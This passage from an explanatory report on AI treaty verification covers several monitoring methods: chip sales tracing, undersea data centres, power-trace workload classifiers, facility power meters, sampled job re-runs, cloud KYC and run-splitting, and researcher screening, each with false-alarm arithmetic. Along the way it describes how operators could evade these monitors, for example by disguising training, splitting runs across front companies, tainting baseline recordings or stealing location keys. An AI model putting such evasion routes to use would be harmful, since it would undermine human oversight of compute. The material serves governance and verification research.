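Companies announce many of these data centres and file public permits for them, so the 46% figure gives little indication of how often the same methods would find a secret project whose owner published nothing. Even with a well-documented site, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using the computers.

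### Chip sales records

A monitor can also start from the chips and trace where they went. Epoch AI has assigned 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner (see the section on counting). Its *Methodology* for these figures divides manufacturers' sales among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, without following individual chips. For example, Nvidia says that roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and analysts estimate each one's share.

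Such estimates show who controls most AI computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle controlled 71% of it at the end of 2025. But these estimates are too coarse to reveal a hidden site. A 1% error in the estimate of 15.7 million chips would be 157,000 chips, more than enough for a site of 100,000 H100s.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI does not name individually. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the owners of the other 3.4 million include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. Most of these owners probably have nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that may stay unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

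That limit holds only if the known owners' chips are at declared sites. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not give locations, so a chip may have a known owner and still be in an unknown building. A treaty monitor with access to manufacturers' records could look for missing chips by comparing deliveries with the chips at each declared site. Scher and colleagues expect this to work even for classified government programmes, because those programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data without seeing all of it.

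Comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number at its sites can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 raised suspicions of smuggling to China, which nobody has proved in court. A gap can also have an innocent cause, because chips may take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. A monitor that compared the two totals too early would suspect many honest buyers.

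Trade statistics can provide another lead. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. A monitor can use a discrepancy like this to choose which trade route to investigate, but someone still has to trace the shipments to a building.

### Informants

People can report a site that no instrument would detect. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors as possible sources. Smaller sites are harder to find this way because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is over 99% if 500 people know about the site, but only 18% if 20 people do.

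A government can choose loyal staff and threaten them all, so the real chance of a tip may be much lower than calculated. Informants can also be honestly mistaken. A technician at a secret military data centre may report a violation without knowing that the treaty permits the work. Still, a tip usually names a place, so the monitor doesn't have to search the whole country.

### Could a data centre hide under the sea?

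A few companies have tested or built data centres in sealed capsules on the seabed, where the water cools them. In September 2026, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser asked in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. They concluded that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs, such as cleaning or reseating a cable connection, require someone on site.

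Once the site was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. Teague and colleagues think detection is much more likely during construction and maintenance. They estimate that only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. With so few ships, even a 10% false-alarm rate would mean investigating only two or three innocent ones. Tracking ships would not help if the cables were already in place when monitoring began.

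Teague and colleagues think a data centre would be much harder to hide on the seabed than underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Their study is therefore reassuring about undersea sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably build on land.

### Searching a million buildings

Suppose a monitor uses satellite images to check one million large buildings once, and five of them are hidden data centres. Suppose also that its software flags 90% of the hidden data centres and 0.1% of the other buildings. That false-alarm rate may be too low, because it allows for only 1,000 false alarms worldwide, and the known cryptocurrency mines in the United States could account for 137 of them.

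The software would flag an average of 4.5 of the five hidden sites, along with 1,000 other buildings, so about 1 alarm in 220 would be real. If its errors on the five sites were independent, it would have a 41% chance of missing at least one.

Now suppose the monitor first uses chip records to narrow the search to 10,000 buildings linked to buyers whose chips it can't account for. The table shows the result if those buildings include four of the five hidden sites, and how it changes if one of the assumptions is too optimistic.

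| Search | Hidden sites included | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Share of the five sites found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 buildings | 5 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 90% |
| 10,000 buildings | 4 | 3.6 | 10 | 26% | 72% |
| 10,000 buildings, with a 2% false-alarm rate | 4 | 3.6 | 200 | 1.8% | 72% |
| 10,000 buildings, with poor chip records | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 18% |

In the second row, inspectors would have about 14 buildings to visit instead of 1,000. The third row allows for the likelihood that buildings with links to chip buyers include many small, lawful data centres, which the software would flag more often than warehouses or shops. The last row shows the greater danger. If a state obtained most of its chips through channels that the records do not cover, narrowing the search would leave the monitor with a short list of suspects that included at most one of the five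 hidden sites.

Dropping the other 990,000 buildings altogether would therefore be a mistake. In the second row's example, they contain one hidden site. The software would have a 90% chance of flagging it, but would also flag about 990 other buildings by mistake. The monitor could visit the 14 most suspicious buildings first and check the rest against permits, ownership records and older images, which costs far less than sending inspectors.

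## Checking what declared data centres are running

After locating a data centre, a monitor still has to find out what the chips inside are doing. A workload check tests whether they are running the jobs their operator declared. This is easier in some ways than searching for hidden buildings, because the monitor can choose its instruments, take readings around the clock and send someone to investigate unclear results. But the monitor may also check every chip every few seconds, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce a huge number of false alarms.

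Scher and Thiergart describe two designs. In the first, a classifier, the monitor records training, inference and other work on its own chips, teaches software to tell them apart, and then applies the software to the operator's chips. In the second, which Kimpson (2026) calls a signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor records the operator's chips while they do permitted work and later flags anything that doesn't resemble the recordings. An alarm from a classifier means that the work looks like training, while one from a signature check means only that the work is unlike what the operator declared. Signature checks are a form of anomaly detection, which did badly on varied network traffic but better on programs with a narrow range of normal behaviour.

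### Classifiers that recognise training

Training leaves physical traces because it involves more steps than inference. A chip running inference only passes data forward through the model. In training, it also works backwards to find how each number in the model should change, and then updates the numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power use dips briefly.

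For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, of which 510 showed training, 170 inference and 250 non-AI work such as sorting. The AI traces came from 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier was about 97% accurate on models left out of its training data, whereas answering "training" every time would have been 55% accurate. The test was narrower than real use because all the inference traces showed the chip processing prompts, and none showed it generating an answer.

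Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It flagged 98.9% of training runs and 3.06% of other runs. They report that 97.4% of flagged runs were training, but 62% of all their runs were training. If 1 in 10,000 runs were forbidden training, the same error rates would mean that about 0.3% of flagged runs were forbidden training.

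The classifier judged 30 seconds of readings at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip doing only lawful work would set off an average of 88 false alarms a day. These would probably be spread very unevenly across jobs, with a few jobs that resemble training raising alarms for as long as they ran and most others raising none.

Both teams found that deliberate disguise lowers detection, though it usually slows the training too.

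It is less clear whether a classifier works on chips and jobs that its makers did not record. Rahman and Tajdari left out one type of chip at a time, and accuracy on undisguised work run on the missing type was still above 99%. New kinds of lawful work may be harder to classify. Kimpson tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings of another model. The one that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled every recording of the model reading prompts as training. The other, which had not learned from such examples, made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one training run hidden beside lawful inference. A monitor could not have known which result to expect.

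The figures that Rahman and Tajdari used come from the operator's own software, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware prevents this. A probe owned by the monitor avoids the problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

### Comparing chips with recordings of declared work

In November 2026 Kimpson tested a signature check on one H200 running a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson gave the software recordings of these activities but none of training. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive readings looked wrong.

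On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, each five seconds to four minutes long, within declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 that were recorded in full, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm figure is weak evidence of how the signature check performs on working chips, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The one alarm came while it was idle. The chip ran inference for only 28.5 minutes, and no alarms in that time is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during inference and none while the chip was idle. The signature check may therefore raise fewer false alarms than the classifier on working chips, but the difference between three alarms and none is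 too small to be sure.

Lawful work that is missing from the recordings will almost always set off a signature check. When Kimpson left out recordings of the model reading prompts, the check flagged every instance of that work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI jobs. These alarms were correct, because the operator had to declare everything, but an operator who forgot to declare a harmless job would look the same as one running something forbidden. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to declare and record far more than three kinds of work.

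Recordings also go out of date. When the check used recordings from a single session, it flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% during the rest of that session. Kimpson recommends spreading the recordings over several days.

An operator who runs training while the monitor is recording can cause a more dangerous failure. The monitor may then treat training as normal and miss it later, without raising more alarms on declared work. A low rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that the check works. Kimpson suggests that monitors witness the recordings and sometimes run known training to see if the alarm goes off.

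### From one chip to 20 million

If each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, together they would raise about 2.3 million an hour. This is a naive extrapolation from one alarm on one mostly idle chip. If all 20 million chips were running inference, Kimpson's 28.5 minutes of data would be consistent with anything from no false alarms to 126 million an hour.

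A sensible monitor would count alarms across all the chips at a site instead of investigating each one. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and each has a ten-second false alarm every 8.8 hours on average. About three chips would be in alarm at any moment. A forbidden run on 8,000 of them would put thousands in alarm at once, so the monitor could investigate only when at least 100 chips were in alarm together and ignore nearly all the random errors.

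Combining results from many chips works only if the chips' errors are independent. A software update that changed how a company runs inference could trigger alarms on every chip at the site within minutes. The rule would also miss a violation that used only 80 chips, about the number needed for a year-long run at the strictest proposed limit.

### Measuring a whole facility's power

A single power meter for the whole data centre would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what such a meter could reveal. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in step. Power use during inference is less regular because users send requests at different times.

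The software looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. Real runs drift because one slow chip holds up all the others. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% of runs that drifted slightly.

Kimpson and colleagues tested new detection software on simulated power readings. When the operator was not hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute window, with the alarm threshold set so that 1% of windows without training would trigger a false alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so ordinary billing records would be useless for detecting training this way.

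No one has yet tried the method on a real facility. The researchers built their own model of inference power and have not compared it with measurements. The 1% rate applies only if real lawful work resembles that model, and some probably does not. Regular batches of inference and groups of servers that only read prompts can both have a rhythm like that of training. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not complete training runs, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three other decision rules, which used more features of the power signal, flagged each of the five at least 97% of the time. A facility running such a job would trigger an alarm in nearly every window until the job finished.

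Small training runs cause a similar problem if the treaty permits them. The software may correctly detect training without showing whether the run is above the limit.

Even if real facilities matched the simulation, a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would be high. A day has 288 windows, so each innocent facility would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day, and 1,000 such facilities would raise about 2,900. If the errors were independent, 94% of innocent facilities would raise at least one false alarm each day.

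### Adding up evidence over a day

A large training run usually lasts weeks, so a monitor doesn't have to decide after five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test that accumulates evidence from one window to the next.

For each window, the software finds roughly what share of 5,000 innocent windows look at least as suspicious. Call this share p. It converts p into a score,

score = 1 / (2√p)

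and multiplies the scores together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. A window of average suspiciousness (p = 0.5) has a score of 0.7 and so reduces the product, while one at the edge of the most suspicious 1% has a score of 5. A window more suspicious than all 5,000 innocent ones has a score of about 35. Two of those in a row, or ten minutes of very obvious training, are enough for an alarm.

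At an innocent facility the scores average about 1, so multiplying them is like staking everything on each of a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. Similarly, the facility has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, however long the test runs, provided its windows are independent and resemble the innocent ones used for comparison.

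In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with the intended 0.1%. It caught 87% of day-long training runs disguised by the strongest method the researchers tried. It would have missed most of the remaining 13% even if it had continued, because their windows looked too much like innocent ones.

The monitor would need to restart the test regularly. The product usually shrinks during lawful work, so evidence against a run that began later would first have to reverse that decline. After a month of lawful work, even the very obvious run in the example above would typically take about 39 hours to trigger an alarm instead of ten minutes. Restarting the test daily avoids this delay, but each restart gives every facility a new chance of a false alarm.

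With daily restarts, 1,000 facilities would raise about one false alarm a day instead of 2,900. Suppose one of them is training in violation of the rule, and the test has an 87% chance of detecting it that day. Then

precision = 0.87 / (0.87 + 999 × 0.001) ≈ 47%

So an alarm that day has slightly less than a 50% chance of being real. If the true false-alarm rate is the 0.15% that the researchers measured, that chance falls to 37%. On days without a violation, every alarm is false. Over a year in which one facility breaks the rule for a month, there would be about 365 false alarms, which a small team of inspectors could investigate.

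Accumulating evidence over many windows reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a lawful job has the same rhythm as training, every window adds to the evidence that it is training, and the test misclassifies it with high confidence. The estimate of one false alarm a day is therefore realistic only if few facilities run such jobs, or if the monitor can recognise them from the operator's declarations.

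### Re-running a sample of jobs

Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could go undetected. In the worst case, a monitor with only power readings could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. When the monitor could also repeat the declared work, the amount that could go undetected fell to 5.9% under the most favourable conditions.

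To repeat a job, the monitor obtains the model, data and code that the operator says it used, runs the job on trusted chips and compares the results. Developers save copies of a model during training, so instead of repeating a whole training run, the monitor can start from one copy and check that the training produces a later one.

Nor does it have to repeat every job. Suppose that the operator has falsely declared a share c of its jobs, and that re-running a false one always exposes it. If the monitor picks n jobs at random from a long list,

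chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| Share of jobs falsely declared | 30 jobs re-run | 300 jobs re-run | 3,000 jobs re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The length of the list hardly affects the chance of detection, so the monitor learns about as much by checking 300 jobs from a list of a million as from a list of 10,000. The operator must hand over its records before the monitor chooses which jobs to check. Otherwise, the operator could fake evidence for only those jobs.

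Sampling jobs without regard to their size can miss a very large one. Suppose a forbidden training run is one of 10,000 jobs but uses 5% of the computing. A random sample of 300 jobs has only a 3% chance of including it. If the monitor instead makes 30 selections in proportion to computing used, the chance rises to 79%. An operator could respond by listing the run as many small jobs, but the monitor would be just as likely to pick at least one of them, because together they would still use 5% of the computing.

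Re-running a declared training job does not always reproduce the original result, even when the declaration is honest. Computers round numbers, and different chips may add them in a different order, which changes the last few digits. Training repeats its calculations so many times that these differences can grow. The monitor therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to allow harmless differences but too narrow to hide a false declaration.

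*OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, sets this tolerance by experiment. Before the audit, an independent party runs the same few short stretches of honest training on several types of chip and records the largest difference in the gradient, the set of adjustments that training would make to the model next. The auditor uses these measurements to decide how large a difference to accept. A type of chip or numerical method that the experiment did not cover could still produce a false mismatch.

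If 1% of an honest operator's jobs fail to match, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mismatch, the same as the chance of catching an operator who has falsely declared 1% of its jobs. To keep an honest operator's chance of any mismatch below 5%, the mismatch rate has to be under about 1 in 5,900. A monitor can tolerate a higher rate if it responds to the first mismatch by repeating the job on the same type of chip that the operator used.

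*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will collapse if the monitor treats every technical bug as a violation, but that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off suspicious mismatches as malfunctions. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false positives.

Re-running also checks only the jobs on the operator's list, so a sample cannot include work that the operator left off. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) mentions sampled re-runs as one way to confirm that chips are running only permitted models, but pairs them with measures to account for undeclared computing. Power readings could be one such measure, since they do not depend on the list.

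### Auditing how a company divides its computing

A rule might limit the total computing a company uses to develop more capable AI, rather than the size of each run. The error in that total would then be the one that matters. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how companies and auditors could produce the disclosures that Lifland had proposed a week earlier.

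The company would log details of every job, such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI and human reviewers would decide which jobs helped make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

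One of Dean and Larsen's suggestions is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects labelled as not making AI more capable, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. A mislabelled project that used 10% of all the computing under this label would have a 96% chance of appearing among the 30, while one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong. This could be difficult because, as they acknowledge, there are many borderline cases and the definition is hard to make precise.

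An error of 6% can cause false alarms near a limit, though it is not itself a false-alarm rate. Suppose the error is six percentage points of a company's total computing, and the company may use at most 15% of that total to make AI more capable, a cap that Larsen and Dean consider. An auditor might estimate 20% for a compliant company using 14%, or 14% for a violator using 20%. If the auditor accused only companies with estimates above 21%, it would never accuse a compliant one, but it would miss many violators.

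This imprecision may be acceptable for a rule meant to slow the whole industry down, since a company that used 20% instead of 15% would still be using much less than the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example of current practice. But it is far too great for finding a single forbidden run. If a company has a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, those could complete about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, which is 750 times the strictest proposed limit.

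## Screening cloud customers, chip buyers and researchers

A developer can break a limit on training by renting chips in someone else's data centre. A monitor can respond by screening the customers who rent chips, the companies that buy them and the researchers who know how to use them. These forms of monitoring are the closest to terrorism screening, because they judge people and firms partly by who they are, and nearly all of the people and firms screened are innocent.

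Large cross-border rentals of AI chips are already common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a November 2025 press report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. A month later the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 similar chips.

### Identity checks and usage flags

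Screening a cloud customer starts with checking who it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes "know your customer" checks in which the provider would establish who really owns the company, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. Banks run similar checks on new accounts.

The provider then counts chip-hours, as it already does for billing. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours of H100 time. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for warnings at set fractions of the legal limit. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a warning at half the limit would come after about 3.5 million chip-hours. The provider wouldn't have to see the customer's data or code.

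Chip-hours don't show whether the customer is training a model, running one or forecasting the weather, so the provider needs other records to tell. Seferis and Fist (2026) report in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers already log traffic between machines, data going in and out, and energy use, and that some also log how busy each chip is. Ansari reports that software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but on jobs that nobody was trying to disguise.

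If the work looks like training, the provider asks the customer to explain it or reports the customer to the authorities. The identity check helps again here, because most customers who train large models are known companies and many would have a licence. A flag on one of them is a benign trigger that a provider can clear in minutes. A flag on a six-month-old company with no visible staff is harder to clear, but many honest start-ups fit that description.

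### Splitting a run between accounts

A customer can stay below a usage limit by dividing one training run between several accounts, much as money launderers divide a large deposit into small ones. Ansari takes two points from *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, which RAND, a US research organisation, published in June 2025. The first is that the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total can help to distinguish AI from other work. The second is that identity checks, unlike usage flags, still apply to a customer who stays below a computing threshold.

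A simplified game shows where the gap in screening is. A developer chooses how to divide a training run among its cloud providers, and the providers choose whether to share their records.

| Developer's choice | Each provider counts each account separately | Providers add up accounts by verified owner |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Flagged | Flagged |
| Ten accounts with the same owner | Missed | Flagged |
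| Ten accounts under ten front companies | Missed | Missed, unless the jobs themselves look connected |

Seferis and Fist think that providers could usually detect split runs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers in place of customers' names. If a developer trains in stages, each job has to load the partly trained model from the previous job, which leaves a trace in the data going in and out. If the jobs run at the same time, they have to exchange updates. Seferis and Fist would count it as a success if evasion stretched a training run from at most 18 months to three years or more, by which time the rest of the field would have moved on.

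Their assumption about central reporting is the hardest to meet, since it requires the United States, Europe and China to cooperate. Training has also become harder to detect from the updates that servers exchange. In experiments they cite, researchers trained small models on separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual, though with only 32 chips.

Looking for connected jobs creates a new base-rate problem, because the monitor has to assess pairs of jobs. Ten thousand large jobs make about 50 million pairs. If 1 innocent pair in 100,000 looks connected by chance, there are 500 false links, while a run split into ten consecutive stages has nine true links. The monitor could discard most of the false links by requiring that one job start soon after the other ends and that both involve a model of the same size. These rules would still flag many honest customers, because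 they pause a job and resume it with a cheaper provider.

### US rules on renting computing

The United States has proposed general identity checks for cloud customers but does not appear to have adopted them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify who their foreign customers are. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreigner if they knew it could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A provider that deliberately ignored a high probability of this would have counted as knowing.

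The proposal relied on two executive orders, one of which the government revoked in January 2025. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still described a glaring gap in the oversight of cloud computing.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had not considered renting out computing power an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a licence. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or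 another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers at this level have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. That is about 760 H100s, roughly enough for 10^25 operations in a year. The INF Tech and Tencent rentals would be well above the threshold. The rule adds up computing across data centres that are networked to work as one, but a customer renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold.

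The rule pushes providers towards identity checks, because they can't comply without finding out who ultimately owns a customer. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude sign of danger, since a Chinese-owned carmaker and a secret weapons project would both need licences. A provider may also find it safer to refuse honest customers whose owners it can't trace.

Broader monitoring could face constitutional objections in the United States. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers whether courts might treat a provider with no reason of its own to monitor customers as an agent of the government. If they did, the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would apply to its monitoring. Collecting records that a provider needs for billing is easier to defend than installing software only to look for violations.

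### Chip buyers and chips that report their location

Chips are diverted when they reach someone the rules bar from having them. Officials can look for diversion by comparing sales and customs records, or by visiting buyers to check that the chips are where they should be (an end-use check). Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025. If 3% of chips are diverted, and a detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest, about 75% of the chips it flags will have been diverted. Screening for diverted chips is therefore much easier than searching for one hidden training run, because diversion is more common.

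A chip can also report its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which the chip answers messages from servers around the world, signing each answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within one millisecond of sending a message, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

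A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but congestion can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The monitor can therefore repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If congestion independently spoils 5% of attempts, all five attempts in a series will fail about once in 3 million times. Repetition doesn't help if an operator's traffic always takes a detour through another country, because every attempt then fails.

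A smuggler can't make a signal travel faster but may be able to steal the key. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem, since anyone with the key could answer the location check from a computer in Singapore while the chip was in Shanghai, and the check would raise no alarm.

Even a perfect location check would flag many honest owners.

| Honest event | What the monitor sees | What could clear the owner |
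|---|---|---|
| Resale | The chip answers from a new buyer's site | A sales record and, where necessary, a licence |
| Repair | The chip goes silent or answers from a workshop | A repair order, and the chip's return by a set date |
| Relocation | The chip answers from another data centre | A notice filed before the move |
| Network delay | The chip seems too far away | A fast reply later or to another server |

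Suppose a monitor tracks a million chips. In one year their owners resell, repair or move 30,000 of them, and smugglers divert 5,000. If all 35,000 fail the location check, only 14% of the alarms indicate smuggling. If honest owners give advance notice for 90% of their moves, the monitor can exclude those, and 63% of the remaining alarms indicate smuggling. Smugglers can file false notices too, so the monitor has to check that each chip reappears at the location given in the notice.

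Under the November rule, BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts many US-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule treats the buyer's country as a warning sign, which affects many honest firms there but gives officials a chance to ask questions before the chips leave. In March 2026 the government withdrew a broader draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

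### Monitoring researchers

Some dangerous work may need so few chips that no check on customers or buyers would reveal it. In a commentary on its draft agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Limits on chips alone would therefore hold back only about a third of them, though some of the others might still need larger-scale testing.

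MIRI's agreement would ban "restricted research", meaning work that makes AI more capable or more efficient, or that helps people evade the monitoring. One way to enforce the ban would be to place auditors inside former AI developers. For example, OpenAI would only build products from existing models, and American and Chinese auditors would check that it did nothing else. MIRI cites as a precedent the two government inspectors stationed at each US nuclear power plant. Developers would also have to report the code for any training run above 10^22 operations, and inspectors would compare it with a list of approved methods.

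These measures screen organisations or computing jobs. Interviews and employment monitoring screen individuals, and the number screened depends on how broadly the monitor defines the group. MIRI estimates that there are about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, 70,000 people at the top AI conferences, and possibly tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI. It guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress in frontier methods might fall to a third of its current rate. Keeping track of where 500 people work would be fairly easy.

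The signs that someone has joined a secret project are vague. A researcher might stop publishing, leave a well-known company without naming a new employer, or move abroad. People also do these things because they are ill, have a baby, found a company or take a lawful defence job. If 5% of innocent researchers stop publishing in a given year and everyone in a secret project does, this sign has a likelihood ratio of 20. Screening 100,000 researchers for it would still flag about 5,000 innocent people.

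The ban is also vague. MIRI acknowledges that it has neither a workable definition of restricted research nor a settled way to verify compliance. Ordinary engineering includes making AI more efficient, for example to fit a model onto a phone. Researchers who can't tell what is forbidden may avoid lawful projects, and interviewers who are also unsure will disagree about whom to report.

Monitoring people will also reveal less as AI does more of the research. MIRI expected this to make verification harder and cited it as a reason to reach an agreement early. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a secret project may need fewer human experts than these estimates assume.

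### Screening 100,000 researchers or 1,000 facilities

Suppose ten of 100,000 researchers work on a covert project, and a yearly screening flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. The table compares this case with screening shorter lists, assumed to include all ten, and with searching for one violator among 1,000 facilities at the same error rates.

| Population screened | Violators | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
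|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 researchers | 10 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 5,000 staff at top companies | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 500 leading researchers | 10 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 1,000 facilities | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |

Inspectors could visit 20 innocent facilities in a year without much difficulty. Investigating 2,000 innocent researchers is also manageable, since at two working days each it would occupy about 18 people full-time for a year. The greater harm is to the researchers, who may lose a job or a visa while under suspicion. If the errors were independent from year to year, 18% of innocent researchers would come under suspicion at least once in ten years.

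The assumed error rates are also optimistic. In the polygraph example, a test with the same detection rate wrongly flagged 16% of innocent employees. At that rate, screening 100,000 researchers would produce about 16,000 false alarms. Shorter lists have another problem, since a government that knew which 500 people were being watched would recruit others.

Screening people has one advantage over screening buildings, because a covert project employs many people and the monitor may need to identify only one of them to find the rest. The monitor can therefore raise the alarm threshold. If scores follow the bell curves used in the first section, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.05% lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 35%. False alarms fall from 2,000 to 50, and the monitor still has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. However, this assumes that the screening's errors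 are independent from one person to the next, and a government that trained all ten to give the same cover story could defeat the screening entirely.

### Weighing a whistleblower's report

Whistleblowers avoid much of this problem because they come to the monitor themselves. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because monitors can use them to check many kinds of claim, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes.

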